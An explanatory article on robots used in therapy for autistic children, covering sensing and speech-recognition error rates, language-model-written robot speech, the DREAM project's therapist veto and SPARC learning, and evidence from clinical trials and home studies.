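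Observers also have to decide what counts as engagement. In the home study, a child counted as engaged while listening to the robot, using the tablet or asking someone else in the room for help. Scores on the QAMQOR scale depend much more on whether the child follows directions. A child who complies only after two or three repetitions gets a 3 out of 5, and one who is unwilling to take part gets a 1, labelled "non-compliance".

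A robot trained on labels from the second scale would learn to treat refusal as a lack of engagement. But a child who covers their ears because the music hurts may be paying close attention to the robot, and a sensible therapist would want the robot to stop rather than try to re-engage the child. Adding more annotators would make the labels more consistent but wouldn't fix this problem, because they would all apply the same definition.

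### Emotions, glances and words

The same difficulties are worse for emotion recognition, because nobody can see a child's feelings directly. Cano and colleagues reviewed 105 studies, 60 of which involved emotion recognition. The studies differed too much in their children, robots and measures for the results to be combined, so the review gives no overall accuracy figure. The emotion labels used to measure accuracy came from sources as different as therapists, the children themselves and other software. A high score against labels from other software shows only that two programs agree.

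Cano and colleagues warn against relying on facial expressions to monitor autistic children. These children may show their feelings through a mixture of movement, voice and gaze that doesn't match the faces in standard training data, and some of the programs were trained on data from adults. Similarly, the QAMQOR results for engagement were generally better with posture than with the face. Cano and colleagues favour combining several signals, including heart rate and skin temperature. But skin temperature changes with the room as well as with stress, and a child who is sensitive to touch may not tolerate a wristband.

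A robot can measure gaze more easily than emotion, but it can misinterpret gaze just as easily. In *Development and evaluation of robotic detection technology for assessing autism*, a robot told stories to children and prompted them when its software detected atypical gaze. Every child listened to the end, but those who scored in the autistic range on a standard assessment received significantly more prompts than the others. An assessment tool is meant to detect such differences, but in therapy the same rule would make the robot correct autistic children most often for looking away, including those who listen well while doing so.

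Cooper and colleagues tested two speech recognisers on two recordings of children in therapy. They used a standard measure, the word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. A small version of OpenAI's Whisper had error rates of 0.39 and 0.49. Vosk had rates of 0.54 and 0.78, and the higher rate means 78 errors for every 100 words in the transcript.

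Those figures are rough. Whisper's best model, rather than a person, produced the reference transcript, so the test measured how much the smaller programs' transcripts differed from one that may itself contain errors. Two recordings are also too few to show much about children in general. Still, a robot that runs on cheap hardware may have to use one of the smaller programs, and differences this large would disrupt many conversations.

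The word error rate also counts all words equally. If a child says "I don't want to play" and the software misses "don't", it has made one error in five words, a rate of 0.2, but reversed the meaning. The measure isn't useful for a child who doesn't speak, which is one reason EmoRobCare's game also accepts pointing and button presses.

At home or in a clinic, the robot must also work out who is speaking, or it might praise a child for an answer the child's mother gave. Shrestha and colleagues tested software that separates voices. The best program missed speech, detected speech that wasn't there or assigned speech to the wrong person. These errors added up to about 30% of the speech time, even though the researchers left out moments when people talked over each other. Two human annotators differed by 10% on the same kind of task.

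### Five wrong responses in forty

In an invented example, a child plays an imitation game for 40 turns and copies the movement correctly in 30 of them. The robot's detector recognises 90% of the correct turns, so the robot praises 27 and withholds praise from 3. The detector rejects 80% of the 10 incorrect turns, so the robot asks for another try after 8 and wrongly praises 2. The robot therefore responds wrongly to 5 of the 40 turns.

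A robot with no camera that praised every turn would be wrong 10 times. The detector halves the number of errors, but it sometimes leads the robot to tell a child who got it right to try again, which the simpler robot never does. Whether this is an improvement depends on the child. Undeserved praise can teach the wrong movement, though a therapist may choose to praise a poor attempt if the child has only just begun to join in. A child who is wrongly told to try again may drop a correct movement, or give up on the game because its rules seem to keep changing.

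The robot may also make the same mistake repeatedly with the same child. If each correct turn had an independent 10% chance of going unrecognised, the robot would miss three in a row only once in a thousand times. But a child with stiff shoulders may raise both arms as high as possible and still not reach the height the detector requires, so the robot would reject the same good effort every time. In the exercises that Billing and colleagues describe, the therapist would step in after three failures and could see what had happened. With no adult watching, the robot might move to an easier exercise and record that the child had not learned this one.

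The same detector also works less well for a struggling child. Suppose another child gets only 10 of the 40 turns right. The robot praises 9 of those and misses 1. Of the 30 incorrect turns, it rejects 24 and praises 6. Wrong responses rise from 5 to 7, and 6 of the robot's 15 pieces of praise are undeserved, compared with 2 of 29 for the first child. The robot's praise is therefore a much less reliable guide for the second child, who has more to learn.

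None of these figures shows how well the robot detects distress, because the detector only sorts turns into correct or incorrect. If a child were distressed in one turn out of 40, a program that never detected distress would be right 97.5% of the time. That single miss could matter more than all five wrong responses in the first child's session. Before a robot runs without an operator, its developers would need to test it on enough upset children to estimate reliably how often it misses distress, and report that rate separately. Those data are hard to collect because researchers should not upset children to get them.

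### When a language model writes the robot's lines

The systems above that choose between stored responses may pick the wrong one, but an adult has had the chance to check that every line is suitable for a child. Adults can't do this with a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text, because it composes new sentences in reply to whatever it receives. They write its instructions, known as a prompt, and the robot then says things that none of them has read. In the NAO system, by contrast, a therapist accepts or rejects each drafted question before the robot speaks.

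*Towards Emotion Co-regulation with LLM-powered Socially Assistive Robots* (Li, Schijve and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built for parents and neurodivergent children. It used MiRo-E, a small animal-like robot with movable ears and a wagging tail. Whisper turned the family's speech into text, a small version of the language model Llama composed a reply, and a third program spoke it. The model received the whole conversation each time, which helped it stay on topic but meant a misheard sentence could affect later replies.

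The researchers tested the robot with the families of two ten-year-old girls, one with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder and one with autism. Each girl and her parent had 15 minutes to build a Lego model under deliberately awkward rules. In the first round, for example, only the parent could see the instructions and only the child could touch the bricks. When the researchers saw signs of stress, they could remotely trigger one of five interventions, such as a breathing exercise or encouragement to refocus. Each intervention had its own prompt, which typically told the language model to keep its answers short and often to end with a question or suggestion.

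Li and colleagues call this supervised autonomy. The label fits the timing, because people decided when the robot should step in, but software chose the words without a person approving them, so "semi-autonomy" would be more accurate. The group also limits the risk by switching the language model off between interventions. The paper reports a positive effect on how the families interacted, along with technical problems. Two families are too few to show how often the model would say something unsuitable.

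EmoRobCare uses a language model in a similar chain. In the fruit game, the model adds a fact after the child's answer. Cooper and colleagues give an example that begins "Pears ripen from the inside out". The sentence is friendly and would pass a filter for offensive language, but it may be too difficult for a child with very little speech, who might have preferred "Well done!" after finding a pear. Filters can detect forbidden words more easily than they can detect whether a sentence suits the child.

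The developers instructed the model to sound like a patient, encouraging friend of the child's own age. In the 2025 paper, they listed stronger protection against offensive language, bias and other unsuitable output as future work. The model also inserts codes that control the robot's face and movements, so a poor reply can come with a matching smile and nod, which may make it more convincing to a child.

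The first tests with the robot took place in June 2026 at Deletrea, a Madrid centre for people with autism and language disorders. Sandra Freire, one of its founders, told El Periódico that the robot was "tremendously motivating" and described it as a co-therapist. The newspaper gives no figures for misheard speech or unsuitable replies. The praise comes from people involved in the tests and concerns a robot working alongside therapists, so it is little evidence of how the robot would perform without them present.

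Privacy can also limit which models a robot uses. Li and colleagues ran all their programs on local computers because data protection rules prevented them from uploading the families' speech. EmoRobCare's developers told El Periódico that getting their models to respond quickly on limited hardware was a main challenge. Both projects therefore chose small models, which generally follow instructions less reliably than the large ones run in data centres. This trade-off should ease as small models improve, but a good result from a large online chatbot doesn't show that the model inside a robot is equally safe.

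Few studies are available to answer this question. Cano and colleagues searched for work published up to June 2026 and found generative AI in only 3 of their 105 studies. A model would need a lot of testing. Suppose it gives an unsuitable reply once in every 1,000 sentences and speaks 40 sentences in a session. Over eight sessions, a child would have about a 27% chance of hearing at least one unsuitable reply. To be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher than one in 1,000, testers would have to check about 3,000 replies and find no unsuitable ones. Those replies would have to be to real children, whose broken or misheard sentences are quite unlike the questions adults type into a chatbot.

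Developers could avoid much of this risk by having the language model choose from lines that an adult has already approved. The model would still help the robot understand unexpected remarks and reply in time. But sometimes no approved line would fit a child's remark about, say, a new Lego set, and the robot would have to use a stalling line.

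## Can a robot act by itself while a therapist keeps a veto?

Software that responds wrongly in five of 40 turns may still be good enough for therapy if an adult can catch its mistakes before they reach the child. DREAM, a European research project from 2014 to 2019, built a therapy robot on this idea, which its researchers called supervised autonomy. This approach was unusual. A 2016 review, *Mapping Robots to Therapy and Educational Objectives for Children with Autism*, counted 19 studies with teleoperated robots, ten with autonomous robots and only three in which a person and software shared control.

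### Why DREAM rejected the alternatives

*How to Build a Supervised Autonomous System for Robot-Enhanced Therapy for Children* (Esteban, Baxter and colleagues, 2017) explains the project's reasoning. Remote control takes an extra person, and because the robot keeps no record of how the child did, staff have more work after the session. *DREAM Lite* (Mazel and Matu, 2019) adds that the operator has to understand the therapy as well as the controls. A school or clinic would therefore need a second skilled adult, which few may be able to afford.

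Esteban and colleagues also consider full autonomy unrealistic and undesirable. They argue that every action in therapy should suit the child's state and the session's goals, and that no program will always choose a suitable one. They also have ethical doubts about leaving vulnerable children to a fully autonomous system. Wood and colleagues, who developed the robot Kaspar, similarly write that sensors are not yet reliable enough for consistent, personalised interaction with autistic children. They consider this both an ethical and a technical problem.

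The demand that every action be appropriate is too strong, because supervised autonomy can't meet it either. Operators press wrong buttons, and a therapist with a veto will miss some of the software's mistakes. DREAM's position needs only the weaker claim that a therapist and a program together make fewer harmful mistakes than the program alone, and that the therapist has less work than an operator would. The *Proceedings of the Workshop on Social Robots in Therapy* (2018), from a workshop Esteban helped organise, repeat the argument but apply the strict standard only to "certain therapeutic scenarios".

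The technical objection is almost a decade old. Language models have since made robots much better at talking, but they have done less to help robots tell whether a child is engaged or upset, so the objection still partly holds. In 2025, Li and colleagues still cited DREAM's approach as the alternative to remote control.

### From the cameras to the therapist's screen

In the DREAM system, the child sits at a small table about 30 cm from a NAO robot. Three ordinary cameras and two Microsoft Kinects, which also measure depth, record the session. Software picks the camera with the clearest view of the child's face and estimates where the child is looking. It also tracks the toys and ten joints of the child's body, detects words from a prepared list and locates sounds.

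This equipment works only if the child faces the table and the toys lie on a plain surface. The speech recogniser could process only English, although the project's clinical psychologists worked in Romania. Esteban and colleagues say none of these limits hampered the therapy.

The software then classifies the child's behaviour in two stages. When NAO waves and says "Do like me!", the first stage gives a probability for each behaviour the therapists have defined, such as waving back. The second stage uses these results and the recent history of the session to estimate the child's engagement, motivation and performance. The classifiers can also find no match. A child who covers their ears might then count as an unknown case instead of a failed wave, unless the software wrongly matches the movement to a defined behaviour.

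The next component chooses an action. Therapists write a script that lists, in order, the robot's actions and the responses they expect from the child. A program called a script manager keeps track of the current step and moves on when the right condition is met. The software usually proposes the next step in the script, but if the child seems to have lost interest, it can instead propose a way to win back the child's attention.

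The therapist can rule out types of behaviour that a particular child finds hard to bear, which might include loud music. The software blocks these before the therapist sees a proposal, so the protection still works when the therapist is looking elsewhere. Other behaviours can't wait for approval. If NAO starts to fall, for example, the software interrupts everything else and tries to limit the damage.

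The therapist's screen shows the script, a set of alternative actions, and the software's estimates of the child's behaviour, engagement and performance. The therapist can let the software's proposed action go ahead or replace it with another. If the software proposes "Try again" to a child who has waved with a stiff arm, the therapist can choose praise instead.

### What DREAM Lite left out

Few schools could install and calibrate five sensors around a table. Near the end of the project, Mazel and Matu therefore described DREAM Lite, a simpler version with only a NAO robot and a tablet. It has the same three exercises in imitation, joint attention and turn-taking. The therapist operates the tablet, so sessions no longer need an assistant to control the robot. The child and therapist can also move around during the exercises, which was difficult with fixed cameras.

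The developers, Mazel and Matu, acknowledge that removing the external sensors "greatly reduced the decision-making capabilities of the robot", but they saw no other feasible way to get it into schools. The therapist again has to notice whether the child has copied a movement. The simpler version also no longer records the child's progress automatically, and in the team's study an observer scored each attempt by hand.

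DREAM Lite is therefore closer to teleoperation through a well-organised set of buttons than to supervised autonomy, because the software has little basis for proposing a response. Mazel and Matu present it as already clinically tested. That is fair for the exercises, but the earlier tests don't show how well a system works if it reads the child differently. HealthDay's *robot assisted therapy beneficial for children with autism* (2026) reports two later randomised trials by psychologists from the project, one in a clinic and one in a real-world setting, but its summary doesn't separate the effect of the robot from the effect of the therapist's veto.

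DREAM Lite also shows that much of the equipment and engineering needed for supervised autonomy goes into the sensors. A therapist can supervise the software only if it can propose actions, and in DREAM that required a special table and a team of engineers.

### Learning from the therapist's corrections

DREAM's researchers also wanted the robot to need less correction over time. Emmanuel Senft, Tony Belpaeme and others developed a method called SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies). The robot proposes an action, a person accepts or corrects it, and the software learns from the decision.

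Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, SPARC lets the supervisor block a bad action before the child experiences it, and the software still learns from the refusal. In an early test with a second robot in place of the child, supervisors had less work when the software learned than when it didn't.

In *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019) then tried the method with real children, in a game about what animals eat. The robot began with no rules about when to act. Its supervisor, called the teacher, picked actions on a tablet and could mark what mattered for each choice, such as a mouse and the wheat near it. The software stored each action with the marked features and a positive score. When the teacher refused an action the robot proposed, the software stored a negative score.

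Twice a second, the software compared the current situation with these stored examples. For each action, it found the most similar example and used its score to predict whether the action would be welcome. If the prediction was good enough, the robot proposed the action on the tablet. It then carried out the action after a short delay unless the teacher cancelled it.

The marked features made learning much faster. The software described each situation with 210 numbers and could choose among 655 actions, far too many combinations for a teacher to demonstrate. With the relevant features marked, the software could ignore the numbers irrelevant to a choice and learn from a few examples.

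### The classroom study

Senft and colleagues tested three versions of a NAO, each with 25 children aged eight to ten, at two primary schools in Plymouth. The children played four rounds of the game on a touchscreen, trying to keep ten animals fed, and took three tests of what they had learned. The first version gave instructions but no help during play. The second learned from the teacher, a psychology PhD student who sat out of the child's view. The third used what the second had learned, and software accepted every action it proposed.

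After a little over three hours of teaching, the robot could run the game without its teacher. It used only actions that she had demonstrated, and its timing was similar to hers, but it used some actions more often than she had and others less often. Children with either of the two helpful robots discovered more correct feeding pairs than children with the passive one. Senft (2018), in *Teaching Robots Social Autonomy From In Situ Human Supervision*, reports a 10 to 30% improvement in game measures.

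The children's test scores didn't improve in the same way. With the passive robot, the children gained on average 12% of the knowledge they had been missing, compared with 11% with the supervised robot and 14% with the autonomous one, and the analysis found no meaningful difference. Senft and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't test a robot that chose its help at random, which might have done as well as the one that learned.

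The teacher's corrections did not decline over the 25 sessions, which is the most important result for supervised autonomy. The numbers of proposals she accepted, proposals she rejected and actions she started herself stayed roughly level. The team had predicted that acceptances would rise and the other two would fall.

In the published log of one minute with the 23rd child, the robot made eight proposals, one every seven or eight seconds. The teacher confirmed two and answered the other six by telling the robot to wait or by choosing something else. She turned down one proposal to congratulate the child, then chose congratulations herself a second and a half later, just after the child had fed another animal. The robot's proposal was right but slightly early, so she had to press two buttons.

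She nevertheless said that the work became easier. In her diary, she described cancelling everything in an early session to avoid unsuitable actions, but by session 12 she was letting the robot do much of what it proposed. Even late in the study, she still tended to refuse valid suggestions. Senft and colleagues attribute the constant workload mainly to the robot, which proposed actions too often and sometimes left her too little time to judge them properly. A robot that made suggestions only when it had a strong reason to might have done better.

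The study involved one teacher, who later became an author of the paper, and the researchers excluded children with special educational needs from the data. A therapist working with autistic children would probably have a harder job. The game also can't show whether the method would learn to recognise distress, because most of the 210 numbers described animals on a screen and recent touches.

In *LEADOR*, Winkle, Senft and Lemaignan (2021) based a general design method on this study and on a robot fitness coach taught by a professional instructor. They favour live teaching because therapists in earlier research made so many intuitive decisions, specific to one patient at one moment, that engineers couldn't turn their practice into general rules. The expert teaches the robot during real sessions until the expert is confident that it can act alone, and can resume teaching at any time.

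*LEADOR* and DREAM have different goals, even though some of the same people worked on both. In DREAM the therapist keeps the veto permanently, whereas in *LEADOR* supervision can end after a training period. An expert's confidence is a weak test of whether to end supervision, because 25 calm sessions may not include a child who becomes seriously upset.

### Watching 40 proposals

In the earlier example, the imitation game had 40 turns, and the software alone responded wrongly in five. If a therapist catches four of those mistakes, only one reaches the child. But the therapist doesn't know in advance which five are wrong, so has to check all 40 proposals to make four corrections.

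The benefit falls quickly if the therapist is busy. Suppose the therapist looks at only half of the proposals and still catches four-fifths of the mistakes among them. On average, that stops two of the five mistakes. A therapist who approves everything without looking stops none, so the session has the same errors as full autonomy, although its records would show that a professional approved every response.

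If the therapist checks every proposal but wrongly rejects one in ten of the 35 good ones, the child misses three or four suitable responses. Adding the one uncaught mistake gives about four and a half poor turns, almost as many as the software's original five. The harm may be smaller, since a therapist who rejects praise may give it a moment later, as the teacher in Plymouth did.

The main objection to supervised autonomy is over-reliance: supervisors will come to trust the software and stop checking it. *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024) cites the "automation conundrum", a principle from general research on automation. The more reliable an automated system becomes, the less likely its overseers are to notice a problem and be able to take over. If better software made one mistake instead of five in every 40 turns, a therapist would see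 39 good proposals for every bad one and would find it harder to keep checking.

The Plymouth study offers only weak evidence on whether supervisors come to over-rely on the robot. The teacher's refusals of valid suggestions suggest that she trusted it too little, but she sometimes typed notes on a laptop at the start of a session while glancing at the robot's proposals. Senft and colleagues treat this as a sign that the work had become lighter, but a supervisor who was starting to over-rely on the robot might do the same. Twenty-five sessions is also a short time compared with a year of using a robot with six children a day, which would give a therapist far more opportunity to stop paying attention.

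DREAM's early work provides no count of therapists' vetoes, because when Esteban and colleagues published their design, the children in their experiments had met only a remote-controlled robot that imitated the planned system.

Even a good count of overrides would be hard to interpret, because a falling rate could mean that the robot's proposals have improved or that the therapist has stopped reading them. Researchers could tell which by adding deliberately wrong proposals to practice sessions, with an adult playing the child, and counting how many the therapist catches. They could repeat the test after several months of use, when the therapist is more likely to rely too much on the robot.

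Whether a therapist can keep a veto also depends on how the clinic uses the time the robot saves. One of DREAM's aims was to free therapists to oversee different children. A therapist who plans another child's therapy after the session can still veto the robot's actions, but one who watches a second child during the session can't also check 40 proposals for the first.

### Before the action or during it

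A therapist's veto can take effect before the robot acts or after it has started. Only the first kind can keep a mistake from reaching the child at all. The table applies three versions of the veto to the 40-turn session, again assuming that the therapist catches four of the five mistakes.

| Type of control | If the therapist does nothing | Button presses | What the child experiences of a caught mistake |
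|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The robot waits | 40 | Nothing, apart from a pause |
| Timed veto | The robot acts after a short delay | 4 | Nothing, apart from a pause |
| Stop button | The robot acts immediately | 4 | The start of it, or all of it |

A stop button works well for a song or a dance, which a therapist can cut short after a few seconds, but it is nearly useless for a short phrase like "No, try again", which the robot finishes before anyone can react. In *Understanding Emotions in Children with Developmental Disabilities during Robot Therapy Using EDA*, the therapist supervising the emotion-reading NAO robot can take over from it but doesn't approve its responses first. Taking over lets the therapist correct the rest of the session, but the child may already have seen the robot respond cheerfully to their crying.

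Requiring approval prevents this but delays every turn, including the 35 in which the software was right. A timed veto saves most of the button presses, but a good delay is hard to choose. In the published minute from Plymouth, the teacher usually took one to three seconds to answer a proposal, while Maure and Bruno's limit for a comfortable response is about one second. A delay short enough to feel natural to the child may therefore be too short for the therapist to use the veto.

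The three versions also behave differently when the robot loses its connection to the therapist's computer. Esteban and colleagues had problems with this connection during DREAM's first phase. Without it, a robot that needs approval does nothing, but a robot with a timed veto carries on unless its designers have programmed it to stop. The therapist may not realise that the cancel button no longer works.

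Designers can use different versions for different actions. The robot could give routine praise immediately, with a stop button for safety, but wait for approval before criticizing a child, making a loud sound or saying a sentence newly written by a language model. In the 40-turn example, the software proposed praise 29 times and another try 11 times. If only the requests for another try needed approval, the therapist would check 11 proposals, three of them mistaken. The two pieces of undeserved praise would get through, but they would probably upset a child less than criticism for a correct movement.

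### When the software is unsure

The therapist would have still less to check if the robot asked for help only when it needed to. DREAM's design includes an alarm that would do this. If the robot detected a technical or ethical reason it couldn't act, it would switch to neutral behaviour and ask the therapist to take over. Esteban and colleagues chose neutral behaviour because a robot that suddenly froze might look unnatural to the child. By 2019 the system only logged events, and the automatic alarm was still a plan.

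Suppose the software marks eight of the 40 turns as uncertain, and those eight include four of the five mistakes. If a therapist handles all eight correctly, one mistake reaches the child, the same result as before with a fifth of the checking. But if the software is confident about most of its mistakes, the uncertain turns might include only one of them, and four would reach the child. A detector may have high confidence even when it rejects every effort by a child with stiff shoulders or mistakes covered ears for hands on the head.

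Developers can check for this in recorded sessions by comparing the software's confidence with therapists' judgements of the same turns. The recordings would need to be of children who were not in the software's training data, because a program can be less accurate and more confident with an unfamiliar child.

The therapist also has to be ready when the robot calls for help. Reinmund and colleagues distinguish shared control, in which the person and the machine are active together, from traded control, in which they take turns. Approving each proposal is shared control, and it keeps the therapist aware of what has just happened. When a robot acts alone until it calls for help, control is traded, and the therapist may have spent the last ten minutes writing notes. The therapist then has to work out why the child is crying before choosing what the robot should do. Reinmund and colleagues reviewed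 42 papers on robots whose autonomy changes during use and found no qualitative evidence about how people experience such robots, so designers have little evidence about how long a therapist would need.

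## What have trials and home use shown?

Trials suggest that therapists get about the same results with a robot as without one. They provide much less evidence about whether the robot needs an operator, because researchers have usually compared a robot with human therapy or with no robot, and hardly ever compared two ways of controlling the same robot. Home studies are more relevant, since a robot left with a family usually runs by itself, but their results are mixed. In a 2026 trial, autistic children who kept a robot at home became less anxious, while those whose parents put it away became more interested in other people.

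### The DREAM project's two trials

*Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder* (David, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials in which children were randomly assigned to therapy with a robot or standard therapy. In the first, 69 children with an average age of 4.4 attended 12 sessions in a clinic. In the second, 63 children with an average age of 5.9 had five sessions with simpler equipment meant for schools and homes. Both trials used the DREAM project's exercises in imitation, joint attention and turn-taking. Children in the robot groups did about as well as those in standard therapy in both trials, and were more engaged in the first.

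A registry entry, Babes-Bolyai University's *The Efficacy of Robot-enhanced Therapy for Children With Autism Spectrum Disorders*, appears to set out the plan for the first trial. Both groups would have the same treatment, based largely on applied behaviour analysis, which teaches skills in small steps and rewards the child for each one. The therapist would give the rewards in one group, while in the other a "semi-autonomous" robot would give them under the therapist's supervision. The entry lists eight sessions of about 45 minutes, but the published figure is 12, so either the researchers changed the plan or the 12 include assessment sessions.

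The entry's description fits the supervised autonomy described in *Developing and Validating a Supervised Autonomous Robotic System for Autism Spectrum Disorders* (Cao, Esteban and colleagues, 2019). Software therefore probably proposed most of the robot's responses in the first trial, with the therapist able to veto them.

The second trial, by contrast, probably tested a robot that a therapist mostly operated. Its equipment matches DREAM Lite, the version that DREAM (2019) designed for schools, which has no external sensors and relies mostly on a therapist to operate it.

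Both robots matched standard therapy, but comparing the two trials cannot show whether the type of control makes a difference. The children in the second trial were a year and a half older, had fewer than half as many sessions and used different equipment. Any of these differences could have hidden an advantage for one type of control.

Neither trial tested a robot without a therapist. Byford reports in *Robot-assisted therapy may help kids with autism* that a human therapist supervised the robot-assisted therapy, so the trials compared therapy from a therapist and a robot to therapy from a therapist alone. The researchers, quoted by HealthDay, conclude that the results help show the value of technology in treating autistic children, and they also mention reducing the human workload of therapy. Equal outcomes don't show that the workload fell. The researchers would need to measure the adults'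 time and effort in each group, including the time spent setting up the robot.

### What "equivalent" means

David and colleagues describe the outcomes as equivalent, which is a stronger claim than saying they found no significant difference. A small trial often finds no significant difference because it has too few children to detect one. In an equivalence trial, the researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference between the treatments that they would consider unimportant. They then calculate a confidence interval, a range of differences that fit the data reasonably well, and claim equivalence only if the whole range falls within the margin.

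Suppose the researchers score imitation out of 20, choose a margin of two points, and find that the robot group finishes half a point ahead on average. If the interval runs from 0.9 points behind to 1.9 points ahead, the treatments are equivalent by this standard. If it runs from three points behind to four ahead, the researchers can't claim equivalence, even though the average difference is the same, because the true difference might be more than two points in either direction.

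The trials are good evidence against a large disadvantage from using the robot, but they were too small to rule out a modest one. With about 35 children in each group, the 90% interval that researchers usually use to test for equivalence extends roughly 0.4 standard deviations on either side of the measured difference. A standard deviation measures how much scores typically vary between children. If it were five points on the imitation test, the trial could rule out only differences of more than about two points, even if both groups had the same average. Taking each child's starting score into account would narrow the interval.

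Equivalent results also don't show that either treatment worked. According to The Star's *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working*, the researchers cautioned that they had no comparison group of children who received no therapy. Four-year-olds can learn a lot in six weeks without a therapist, and they may do better on a test because they have taken it before, so both groups might have improved equally without treatment.

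A treatment that matches standard therapy in a trial is usually assumed to work, because standard therapy already has evidence behind it. This is reasonable if the standard therapy in the trial lasted long enough to have an effect, so it is more convincing for 12 sessions than for five. Behavioural programmes for young autistic children often take many hours a week for a year or more. Five sessions may be too few for a child to benefit much from either treatment, in which case the two would likely show similar results.

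The higher engagement in the first trial is more encouraging. The Star reports that the researchers measured it by smiling and eye contact. A robot's novelty can easily hold a child's attention for one session, but that effect should weaken over six weeks of twice-weekly sessions. Byford reports that the children with the robot also seemed less likely to lose interest in the training.

The children in the robot group were more engaged, but they learned no more than the comparison group. Perhaps their extra attention went to the robot rather than the skill, or perhaps the trial was too short for the benefit to appear. Engagement may still matter to a family if it means that the child goes to therapy willingly. But many studies measure little besides engagement, which can't show whether a child has made progress.

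In the second trial, children imitated the robot better than they imitated a person. A NAO robot makes a few simple movements in much the same way each time, so it may just be easier to copy. The therapy is meant to help children imitate other people, and only a test with a person can show whether it has.

### Other trials, by who was in control

Smaller trials have tested both human-controlled and autonomous robots. *Comparing the effectiveness of robot-based to human-based intervention in improving joint attention* (Law and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier trial by Srinivasan and colleagues in which a person controlled a NAO robot. Thirty-six school-aged children played movement games with the robot, played rhythm games led mainly by a person, or received their usual care. Joint attention improved in the rhythm and usual-care groups but not in the robot group.

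The groups aren't comparable, according to So and colleagues, because NAO couldn't perform the whole-body movements in the rhythm games, so the children who worked with it practised different movements. The apparently poor result for operated robots may therefore be due to the limits of NAO's body, which would also have constrained a better operator or a better program.

In the joint-attention trial where NAO started video clips as rewards, software registered whether the child had succeeded. Zheng and colleagues gave toddlers four sessions of about ten minutes each, while a comparison group stayed on a waiting list and continued any treatment they were already receiving. *Information and communication technologies-based interventions for children with autism spectrum conditions* reports small, non-significant differences between the groups, both in the robot's own tasks and outside them.

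That review counts nine children in the robot group and 11 on the waiting list. Gómez-Espinosa, Moreno and Pérez-de la Cruz (2024), in *Assisted Robots in Therapies for Children with Autism in Early Childhood*, give 12 and 11, but a total of 20. The discrepancy would be explained if all three children who left upset at the first session were in the robot group. In that case, a quarter of the children assigned to the robot couldn't tolerate it, and the average results exclude them. Gómez-Espinosa and colleagues also report that some children got significantly better at the robot's tasks while others got worse, and that such a system may not suit every young autistic child.

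These results don't show that the operator's absence caused the distress, because a talking robot may frighten a toddler whether or not a person controls it. An operator could have quietened the robot at the first sign of distress, but nobody knows whether that would have kept the three children in the trial.

Other trials have had better results. *Social Humanoid Robots for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorders* describes a trial in which 73 children had pivotal response treatment (a therapy that builds on a child's own interests), the same treatment with a NAO robot, or standard care. The children with the robot improved most in social communication. In a much smaller trial, 14 children had ten group sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy with or without NAO, and those with the robot improved more in understanding emotions. *Robot-assisted therapy improves communication in autistic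 children* (Hedrih, 2025) reports another trial in which the robot group improved more than both a control group and children who had a comparable programme with a human therapist.

Hedrih's example matters because it includes the kind of control group that David and colleagues lacked. But all these trials compare having a robot with not having one. Reviews typically sort such trials by the therapy or the skill it teaches, so a clinic that reads only the summaries may not learn whether a person was choosing the robot's responses. It could then easily mistake a good result with an operated robot for evidence in favour of an autonomous one.

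### A month at home without an operator

Researchers seldom place an operator in a family's home for weeks, so most of the evidence on robots that choose their own responses comes from home studies. In *Improving social skills in children with ASD using a long-term, in-home social robot*, Scassellati and colleagues (2018) left an autonomous robot with 12 autistic children aged 6 to 12 for a month. Each child spent half an hour a day playing games with the robot and a caregiver, telling stories about emotions, practising seeing things from another person's point of view and putting events in order. The robot made the games easier or harder based on how the child had done before.

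The children stayed engaged for the whole month. Their joint attention with an adult also improved when the robot was not there, which is the result therapists want. Caregivers reported that the children needed less prompting and communicated more. However, there was no control group, and a month of daily half-hour sessions gives a child up to 15 hours of structured play with a parent. Playing the same games from a book might have helped just as much.

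Clabaugh and colleagues (2019) also left a fully autonomous robot for about a month in the homes of 17 autistic children aged three to seven. Their paper, *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot*, describes how the robot used reinforcement learning to adjust the difficulty of its games and the kind of feedback it gave. Every child improved at the skills in the games, and the families found the robot useful. This study had no control group either, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the robot rather than from a month of practice.

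The maths games in Clabaugh and colleagues' study also suited a robot without an operator. The children answered on a tablet, so the software could check each answer without interpreting a face or a gesture. It could therefore select the next question well even if it was poor at detecting the child's mood. A robot that teaches waving or turn-taking has to interpret much more of what the child is doing.

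Both studies show that a robot can run for weeks in a home and keep a child's interest, but not that the family could have left the child alone with it. The 2018 study is especially limited on this point because a caregiver took part by design.

### Taking the robot away

*Engagement Is Not Transfer* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the most informative recent home study, recruited 40 autistic children aged five to nine whose families had owned a Qrobot for no more than three months. Qrobot is a penguin-shaped desktop robot that the Chinese company Tencent helped develop. It answers spoken requests, tells stories, plays music and runs quizzes, some of which ask children to name feelings in pictures. The study randomly assigned 20 families to keep using the robot as usual and 20 to put it out of the child's sight and reach for eight weeks.

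Parents rated their child's social motivation (how much the child seeks and enjoys company), empathy and anxiety. The children took a test in which they chose what people were feeling from pictures of their eyes, and they answered questions about their own anxiety and low mood. The table gives average scores at the start and after eight weeks, when 19 children who kept the robot and 18 who no longer had it still provided usable data.

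| Measure | Kept the robot | Robot put away | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social motivation, rated by parent | 35.1 → 30.2 | 32.8 → 41.2 | Higher |
| Reading emotions from eyes, child's test | 13.8 → 13.3 | 13.8 → 16.6 | Higher |
| Empathy, rated by parent | 37.4 → 34.9 | 34.8 → 40.6 | Higher |
| Anxiety, rated by parent | 37.8 → 32.6 | 40.4 → 40.2 | Lower |
| Anxiety and low mood, child's answers | 64.0 → 40.2 | 69.2 → 68.8 | Lower |

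At the end, all five differences between the groups were statistically significant. In interviews, parents described similar differences. One child who kept the robot took it into a corner when guests came. Another could answer the robot's questions about emotions but seemed confused or indifferent when his little sister cried. In the third week, a boy in the other group began bringing picture books to his parents and asking them to read. He also sometimes tried to join other children at the playground.

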